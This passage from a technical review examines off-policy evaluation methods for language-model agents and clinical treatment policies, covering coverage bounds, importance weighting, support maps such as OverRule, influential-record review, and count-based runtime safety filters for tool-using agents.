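They connect coverage to precision through a lower bound, the *coverage-limited efficiency* bound:

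standard error ≥ σ × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²) / √n.

Here α is the probability that the target policy produces a response in the region, which is 0.9 by construction. The coverage estimates β, the same probability for the behavior policy. The term χ² measures how uneven the weights are inside the region, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of the score when GPT-5 scores the same response repeatedly.

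The bound follows from the second moment of the weights. The average weight in the region is α/β, so even with equal weights, the region would contribute β × (α/β)² = α²/β. Uneven weights multiply this by 1 + χ².

The cutoff of 0.7 depends heavily on σ. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes a standard error of about 0.005. With 5,000 records and equal weights in the region, the bound reaches that level at a coverage of 0.7 only if σ is about 0.33. If σ were 0.1, coverage could fall to about 0.06 before the bound reached that level. GPT-5 scored each response only once, so σ is unknown. If a scorer always gives the same text the same score, σ and the bound are both zero, however imprecise the estimate is.

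### How much of the loss coverage explains

Landesberg and Narayan also report a factor by which limited overlap inflates the standard error. If this factor is the product of the coverage penalty α/√β and the mismatch term √(1 + χ²), as the bound implies, most of it comes from the mismatch:

| Target policy | Coverage | Coverage penalty | Reported factor | Part left for mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
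| Same model, new seed | 79.6% | 1.01 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Changed prompt | 49.4% | 1.28 | 60.5 | 47 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 2.06 | 23.8 | 11.5 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 1.78 | 37.6 | 21 |

The changed prompt has better coverage than the larger model and the unhelpful policy, but it has the largest factor. The problem is therefore more that the weights of typical responses were extremely uneven than that the old model seldom wrote such responses.

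The size of the mismatch is also uncertain. If it comes from the logged weights, the factor for 4,961 records can't exceed 0.9 × √4,961, or about 63, which it would reach if a single response had all the weight in the region. The changed prompt's factor is 60.5, close to this limit. Either poor overlap or a single badly wrong probability could produce such a response.

A simulation in the appendix uses exact weights, so it gives better evidence that poor overlap alone can ruin these estimates. For medium and large differences between policies, coverage fell from above 0.8 with 25 tokens to below 0.01 with 400, and the error of the inverse-propensity estimate grew from about 0.02 to 0.5.

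But the outcome in this simulation depends only on the first token, so a weight for that token alone would give an unbiased estimate whose precision does not depend on the string's length. The simulation therefore shows that weights for whole strings fail, not that the log is useless. The earlier example of the refund call and its reasoning text has the same problem.

Coverage can also be perfect when overlap fails, because it depends only on logged responses. The agent that never paid customers without a receipt is an example, if each decision is treated as a one-token response. The revised agent would hand over with probability 0.6 and pay with probability 0.4, so the surprisals are 0.51 and 0.92. The limit from step 2 is 0.92, so both actions are in the region. Coverage is 100%, although the log contains no payments to these customers.

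### The identical-model control

The copy of the behavior model shows how much measurement error there was. Its effective sample size was 26.2% instead of 100%. Its coverage was 79.6% instead of about 90%, which is the share of the behavior model's own responses that the region contains. With 4,961 responses, chance would typically move the coverage by less than one percentage point.

Random errors in the weights could explain the low effective sample size, but they don't easily explain the low coverage. If the errors affected fresh and logged responses alike, they would also shift the limit, and coverage would stay near 90%. The 10-point shortfall suggests a systematic difference between the two sets of responses or in how the software scored them. It also leaves the result for identical policies only about 10 points above the 0.7 cutoff.

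Errors as large as those in the control probably do not explain the whole failure. They reduced the effective sample size by a factor of about four for the identical model, while it fell by a factor of more than 100 for the changed prompt. But errors may be larger when the policies differ. For example, all the policies ran at a temperature of 0.7. If the token probabilities did not account for this, the error would cancel for the identical model but not for the other policies.

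Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate wrong probabilities from poor coverage. They argue that if wrong probabilities were the only problem, smoothing should have improved the rankings more. This argument is unconvincing because averaging wrong weights does not correct them.

### Two methods without token probabilities

Two methods from 2026 avoid token probabilities altogether, but neither removes the need for support in the log.

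*OTROPE* chooses weights using the same numerical text space as its distance check, described earlier. It needs logged responses with human labels and fresh, unlabeled responses from the target policy. The weights minimize the total distance between the weighted log and the target's responses. In the simplest version, a logged response's weight is the share of target responses that are closer to it than to any other logged response. The estimate is the average score that automated judges give the target's responses, plus the weighted average of the judges' errors on the logged responses.

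OTROPE works for commercial models that do not reveal their probabilities. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4 as the target and a weighted combination of small judges, its average error in the estimated win rate was 0.049, compared with 0.088 for a doubly robust estimate that used ratios from a classifier. On RewardBench 2, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, the errors were 0.103 for OTROPE and 0.125 for the doubly robust estimate. That advantage is less certain because the standard deviation of OTROPE's error over ten runs was 0.077.

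The method's proof assumes that the log can cover every region of the text space where the target policy writes, and that the judges' errors change gradually across that space. Covering regions is easier than covering exact strings, since two wordings of the same refund can stand in for each other. If the judges are accurate everywhere, the weights hardly matter. Otherwise, more labels may help only slowly, because one part of the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is roughly the number of dimensions in which the logged texts vary. With d = 10, halving this part takes 1,024 times as many labels.

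These weights always add up to 1, so their average can't reveal a gap the way the average importance ratio did for the agent that never paid. In that example, the method would match the revised agent's payments to logged handovers. If the automated judges predicted no harm, the estimate would be 1%, the harm rate of handovers, when the true rate is 8.6%.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* evaluates agents over whole episodes. It uses the log to train a *world model*, a simulator of the agent's surroundings. The simulator represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers, and generates the next one by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The target agent reads the result and chooses an action, and the simulator and agent alternate until the episode ends. Another component predicts the rewards, and the estimate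 is their average total over many simulated episodes, with no ratios to multiply over a long trajectory.

In six tests on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and web shopping, the rank correlation between estimated and actual performance averaged 0.82. Five of the tests ranked only five variants of one agent that differed in how often they acted at random. With so few variants, the correlations are very uncertain, and one has a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1.00. Weighted importance sampling did equally well or better in three of the six tests, although the paper attributes that method's good results to numerical ties. Even a correct ranking does not provide a harm rate.

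The simulator steers its observations toward those that make the target agent's later actions probable. Exact importance ratios would cancel this steering, because a customer's reply to a given message doesn't depend on which agent the company is testing. The method leaves out the unknown behavior-policy probabilities, so the steering remains, and simulated customers may reply in ways that suit the target agent. This is another reason to be careful with the estimated values, although steering did help with ranking. In a single run without it, the correlation for web shopping fell from 0.90 to 0.30.

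Leaving out those probabilities also keeps the simulation close to the logged data, and the tests did not include policies that act entirely outside that data. If the log has no large refunds, the simulator has no examples of what follows one, but it will still generate a plausible next message and a reward. The company would need a support map to know that this part of the simulation has no basis in the log.

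## Support maps and overlap checks on records of real decisions

The three-row support map for the refund log worked because someone had already sorted the requests into useful types. Real records can have hundreds of features, and nobody knows beforehand which combinations matter. OverRule, the algorithm in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, learns the groups from the data and describes them in short rules that a doctor or manager can read.

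### How OverRule works

OverRule finds the states that meet two conditions. The log must contain similar states, and the behavior policy must have a reasonable probability of taking every action the target policy may take there. With b and t again the behavior and target policies' probabilities, and ε a chosen threshold, the second condition defines the set

B = {s : b(a|s) > ε for every action a with t(a|s) > 0}.

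The first condition defines a set S, the smallest region that contains at least a share α (for example, 98%) of the logged states. The supported region is the intersection of S and B.

S is necessary because a fitted model returns a propensity for any state, even one unlike anything in the log. The paper illustrates this with iris measurements, looking for overlap between two species and leaving out a third species. MaxBox, an older method that doesn't check where the data lie, drew a region that included several flowers of the omitted species.

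The algorithm has three steps:

1. Scatter artificial states evenly over all possible combinations of features. Learn rules that keep at least a share α of the logged states and as few artificial ones as possible.
2. Fit a propensity model to the logged states that these rules keep. Mark each state where every action the target policy may take has an estimated propensity of at least ε.
3. Learn a second set of rules that keeps most of the marked states, such as 90%, and as few unmarked ones as possible.

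Both searches penalize extra rules and conditions, which keeps the description short.

Suppose a company has logged 2,000 refund requests, all from private customers, and sets ε to 0.1:

| Customer | Receipt | Amount | Logged requests | Old agent pays | Revised agent pays | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Small | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Private | Yes | Large | 500 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes |
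| Private | No | Small | 200 | 0.04 | 0.40 | No |
| Private | No | Large | 100 | 0.02 | 0 | Yes |
| Business | Yes | Small | 0 | 0.60 (fitted) | 0.80 | No |

The first set of rules would be "private customer", which excludes the last row even though the model gives it an adequate propensity of 0.60. The revised agent never pays in the fourth row, so only escalations need support there, and the old agent escalates 98% of these requests. The second set of rules would be "has a receipt" or "large amount". Together the rules cover 1,800 of the 2,000 requests. The other 200 account for 80 of the 1,290 payments the revised agent would make, or about 6%.

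The definition of B is crude in that it depends only on whether the target policy might take an action, not how often. A state can fail because of an action the target policy almost never takes, even though such actions add little to the variance, as shown earlier. This matters for language-model agents, which usually give every action some probability. With more than ten possible actions and a threshold of 0.1, no state could qualify, because the propensities would have to add up to more than 1. A company would have to ignore actions the target policy almost never takes, or limit the importance ratio instead.

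### Rules learned from real records

The paper tests OverRule on data that combine a randomized trial of the job-training program described earlier with people from outside the trial. Everyone who received the training was in the trial, so the paper treats trial membership as the true region of overlap. It measures success by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy inside the region and the accuracy outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. A logistic regression scored 0.96, OverRule's simplified description of the regression's results scored 0.88, and MaxBox scored 0.80. OverRule's rules made sense, since they excluded combinations missing from the data, such as a high income without a degree, and reflected the program's requirement that participants be unemployed.

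A second application used insurance claims from surgery patients who had received opioids to find which patients might plausibly get either a dose in the top 15% or a lower one. OverRule's region covered 27% of patients, and its balanced accuracy was 0.90. Before seeing the rules, two surgeons and a medical student said which factors they expected to matter. They were right about muscle, bone and heart surgery, but one also expected a history of psychiatric disease, which appeared in no rule. They were surprised that one rule divided heart patients according to urinary and genital surgery. The division arose partly because hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures.

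The third application is closest to evaluating an agent, because it has a target policy. The policy follows a guideline for treating urinary tract infections, which recommends one of three antibiotics depending on the patient's history and local resistance. The data covered 64,593 patients at two academic medical centers. OverRule's region contained 64% of them, mainly women treated as outpatients and hospitalized women without signs of serious complications. It also contained 96% of the roughly 14,000 women whom the researchers had selected as clearly eligible for the guideline. An infectious-disease specialist found that the rules had a clear clinical meaning but questioned some of the exclusions. For example, controlled congestive heart failure is not a reason to depart from the guideline.

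The expert reviews are good evidence that people can understand and criticize such rules, but weaker evidence that the regions are right, because the experts judged whether the rules were plausible and had no independent knowledge of the propensities. The accuracy of 0.90 for opioids is also limited evidence that the regions are right, because it measures agreement with the fitted propensity model and would be just as high if the rules reproduced that model's mistakes.

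### How settings and features change the map

In the refund table, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.03 would make the whole log look supported, even though the 200 small requests without a receipt would still contain only about eight payments. A propensity threshold ignores the number of records. A propensity of 0.04 gives about 400 examples in 10,000 requests, while a propensity of 0.2 gives only about two in ten requests. The result also depends on the propensity model, since these payments would pass the original threshold if the model estimated their propensity at 0.12 instead of 0.04.

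The researchers reran the opioid analysis with different settings, including a higher α and a rule search that kept more of the marked patients. The region then covered 36% of patients, up from 27%. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but a company that reports a map should also report how much of it stays the same when the settings change.

The first set of rules can also miss a real gap. In a simulation with 10,000 records and 22 yes-or-no features, the researchers deleted every record in which two common features occurred together, about a quarter of the data. With α at 0.95 and a high penalty on conditions, OverRule never found this gap. Excluding a feature that occurs in 1% of records removes only 1% of the data but halves the space of possible states. Five such exclusions use up the permitted 5% and leave so little space that describing the real gap no longer justifies the added penalty.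 With α at 0.98 or above and a wide enough search, OverRule always found the gap.

A high α also has drawbacks. When the researchers deleted all men with irregular heartbeats from a sample of the antibiotic data, OverRule recovered this gap in only 62% of runs at an α of 0.98 or 0.99. It also produced many rules about pairs of rare features that never occurred together in the sample, such as two antibiotics. Two unrelated features that each occur in 1% of 5,000 records have a 60% chance of never appearing in the same record. Such rules describe the log correctly, but a reader can't tell from them whether the behavior policy or the world makes the combination impossible.

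The most serious errors come from missing features. Suppose the company left the receipt out of the table. Small requests from private customers would become a single state with 1,400 requests and an average refund propensity of 0.52, and the map would mark it as supported. The eight payments without a receipt would each have a weight of 0.4/0.52, or about 0.77, instead of 10, so together they would represent about six of the revised agent's payments instead of 80. If fraud is more common without a receipt, the estimated harm would be too low. No threshold can fix this, because 0.52 is the merged state's true propensity.

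Choosing how to describe a hospital patient's state can be difficult even for experts. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used intensive-care records to derive treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sorted the patients' measurements into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. When they repeated the sorting from four other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. The experiment compared learned policies, not support maps, but propensities calculated for each cluster would probably be unstable too.

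### How few sepsis patients supported the estimates

Gottesman and colleagues also checked how much of the data their estimates used. The records covered 19,275 patients. Every four hours, doctors chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, and the researchers grouped these combinations into 25 possible actions. The researchers learned a policy from 80% of the patients, evaluated it on the other 3,855, and repeated this with 50 random divisions of the data.

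| Policy | Patients with nonzero weight | Their average stay, in four-hour intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common action in each state | 167 | 6 |
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 |

On average, fewer than 1% of the test patients contributed to the evaluation of the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues call the counts in the table effective sample sizes, but the usual formula would give a lower figure unless all the nonzero weights were equal. Even the deterministic policy that followed the doctors' decisions as closely as possible had only 167 usable patients.

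These patients were also unusual, because long stays rarely match a deterministic policy at every step. If the doctors agreed with the policy 60% of the time, about 13% of stays with four decisions would match throughout, but only 0.13% of stays with 13 decisions.

As a result, a policy of never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs appeared to outperform every other policy, including the doctors' own. The only patients who matched it throughout had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. A related flaw was that the learned policy recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many died anyway, so the algorithm's data had poor outcomes for aggressive treatment and almost no examples of minimal treatment.

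A doubly robust estimate made the learned policy look better than the doctors, but this was also misleading. On the scale Gottesman and colleagues used, a value of 50 already meant no deaths, yet the outcome model estimated about 70 for the learned policy. They recommend always checking the distribution of the weights and evaluating only policies that resemble what doctors already do.

Larger datasets have not eliminated the problem. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea and found an effective sample size of 0.21%, or about 94 patients. Long trajectories can't explain this, because each patient had only two decisions, but treatment use was very uneven. One drug combination accounted for 58.9% of patients, and another option for only 1.7%.

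Rhee therefore ruled out importance weighting and used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a model to predict the later outcome of each action in each state. To value a decision, the model uses its own prediction of the outcome that would follow the target policy's next action. The method estimated a small improvement over the doctors (p = 0.048). But when Rhee adjusted each outcome by subtracting the part predicted by the patient's initial condition, the estimated improvement fell by half and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.132). An outcome model avoids extreme weights, but it can still attribute differences between patients to treatment.

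### What a clinician found in the most influential records

When an estimate depends on a few records, someone can read them. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, worked out how to find these records efficiently. They define the influence of a record as

|estimate without the record − estimate| / |estimate|,

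and flag a record for review if its influence is above 5%. For fitted Q-evaluation, a record is a single transition, consisting of a state, an action and what happened next. For importance weighting, it is usually a whole trajectory.

Some flagged transitions are dead ends, meaning they lead to a state where no similar record contains the action the target policy would take next. The method then classifies the data as unable to support an evaluation. In a simulation of cancer treatment, one example had a dead end, and its estimate was off by 38%. Two other examples had flagged transitions but no dead end, and their estimates were off by 8% and 23%. The difference was that the estimate with the 23% error depended on highly unusual patients. Someone who knows the disease has to tell these two cases apart.

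The researchers then applied the method to intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The target policy chose the most common treatment among the 50 most similar states. Of 6,863 transitions from 346 patients, six had an influence above the threshold, and an intensive-care doctor helped review them. In one, with an influence of 29%, the patient's blood pressure appeared to fall sharply, yet nobody treated it. The patient was alert and the readings before and after were normal, so the doctor concluded that the low reading was probably a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another, the patient suddenly got worse but the record showed treatment only at the next step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected these two records, neither was above the threshold.

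The short review was worthwhile because it found two apparent data errors among six records. It doesn't show how common errors are in the whole dataset, because nobody reviewed ordinary records for comparison. Reviewers should judge records without knowing which way each one moves the estimate, because that knowledge could bias them. For example, a company that wants to deploy an agent might look harder for faults in the harmful cases.

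Reviewing influential records also cannot reveal a gap if the missing action never occurs in the log. In the earlier log of 10,000 refund requests, suppose the supported part of the estimate is 150 harmful cases. If the log includes a harmful large refund with a weight of 900, the estimate rises to 1,050 and that record has an influence of about 86%. Usually the log has no large refund, and each harmful disputed refund, with a weight of 10, has an influence of nearly 7%. The 5% rule would then send all of these harmful disputed refunds to a reviewer and none of the large-amount requests. Gottesman and colleagues caution that their diagnostics are not exhaustive.

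### The health coach with seven users

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, seven students used the deployed coach in 23 sessions totaling 350 turns and rated 280 of its responses. At each turn, the coach could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and its style was concise or detailed. The fitted propensities had calibration errors of 0.157 for tool and 0.050 for style.

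The clipping rate mentioned earlier, at most 0.29% of ratios at the cap of 50, is at most one turn in 350. This rate could not have been high, because with correct propensities the ratios average at most 1, so on average no more than one in 50 can exceed 50. The expected rate is therefore between 0% and 2%, or zero to seven turns in a log of this size. A policy with no support at all would have a rate of 0%.

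A log this small also can't measure the rate precisely. If the true rate were 1%, half the maximum, 350 independent turns would still include at most one capped ratio about 13% of the time. Turns from the same seven people are not independent, which adds to the uncertainty. Even a single capped ratio could matter, since a weight of 50 is about a seventh of the total if 350 weights average 1.

The study mainly compares a coach that always uses a tool with one that never does. For the first, the researchers drew the type of tool from the logged mix in similar turns "to maintain overlap". This was a sensible choice because it keeps rarely used tools from producing unusually large weights. If the old coach used some tool with probability u in a state, the new policy's probability of any particular tool is that tool's propensity divided by u. The tool part of the importance ratio is then 1/u for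 every tool, including email, which occurred in only seven turns.

The comparison still requires u to be above 0 in every state, including turns where the user only says thank you. For the coach that never uses a tool, u must also be below 1. Tool use peaked at 70% and fell to 26.3% from turn 15 onward. If u were the same in all late turns, the ratio would be 3.8. If u were 50% in half of them and 2.6% in the other half, the average would be the same, but the ratio in the second half would be about 38. That is still below the cap, so the clipping rate would be the same in both cases. A company running an agent like this would learn more from a table of how often the agent used a tool in each kind of turn.

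Always using a tool had a combined score of 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The intervals overlap, and they come from resampling sessions of the same seven people, so they are weak evidence about other users. The always-tool policy scored lower than the never-tool policy on both components reported separately, tool performance and user satisfaction. According to the study, this is because the combined score weights the components differently for different users, but this log doesn't provide enough evidence to support a ranking that depends on the weighting.

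The differences between groups of users are even less certain. The study reports that always using a tool greatly reduced satisfaction among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but it divides seven users into four groups, so at least one group has only one person. The satisfaction estimates also depend on a second set of fitted propensities, because users rated only 80% of turns. A turn is useful for this estimate only if the coach took the action being evaluated and the user rated the turn, and the cap on importance ratios doesn't cover the rating condition.

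The researchers acknowledge the small sample and the uncertain propensities, but conclude from their diagnostics that the method is "stable enough" to guide changes to the coach without new user trials. The diagnostics don't justify this conclusion, because they include calibration errors, rating rates and the clipping rate, but no effective sample size and no count of relevant actions by type of turn or user. The study is more convincing as evidence that an agent should record its propensities from the start.

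### Guarantees that depend on the smallest count

A safety guarantee can also depend directly on counts. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a filter that blocks some of an agent's tool calls to keep the probability of irreversible harm below a limit. Baheri and Wei reduce the state to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. They then estimate from the log how often each combination of state and action leads to each possible next state.

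Before looking at the log, they fix the number of records n they will use for each combination. The estimated probabilities of the next states can then differ from the true ones by at most

√((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ)),

where the difference is the sum over all next states, k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of combinations, and δ is the accepted chance that any of these limits is wrong. If the log has fewer than n records for a combination, the method treats its probabilities as completely unknown.

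For the three types of refund request, with two actions each and two possible outcomes, R is 6 and k is 2. Suppose δ is 5% and the harm rate in the log is 20%. The true rate could be as high as about 22.5% with n = 4,500, or about 45% with n = 45. For large refunds, which the log probably doesn't contain, it could be as high as 100%.

The guarantee for a whole task depends on the smallest n among the combinations that an agent behind the filter could reach. Millions of routine records don't compensate for one reachable action with only 45 records. The company can collect more examples of that action or have the filter block it. Baheri and Wei block an unobserved action only if it could lead to harm. In their file-system test, this blocked 4.2% of combinations, while a simpler rule against every combination with fewer than ten records blocked 80.2%.

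Merging states would raise the counts, but it can break the guarantee's assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. When Baheri and Wei left out of the state description whether the agent had obtained confirmation, a statistical test rejected this assumption for four of the seven combinations it could check. They warn that passing such a test never proves that a state description is adequate.
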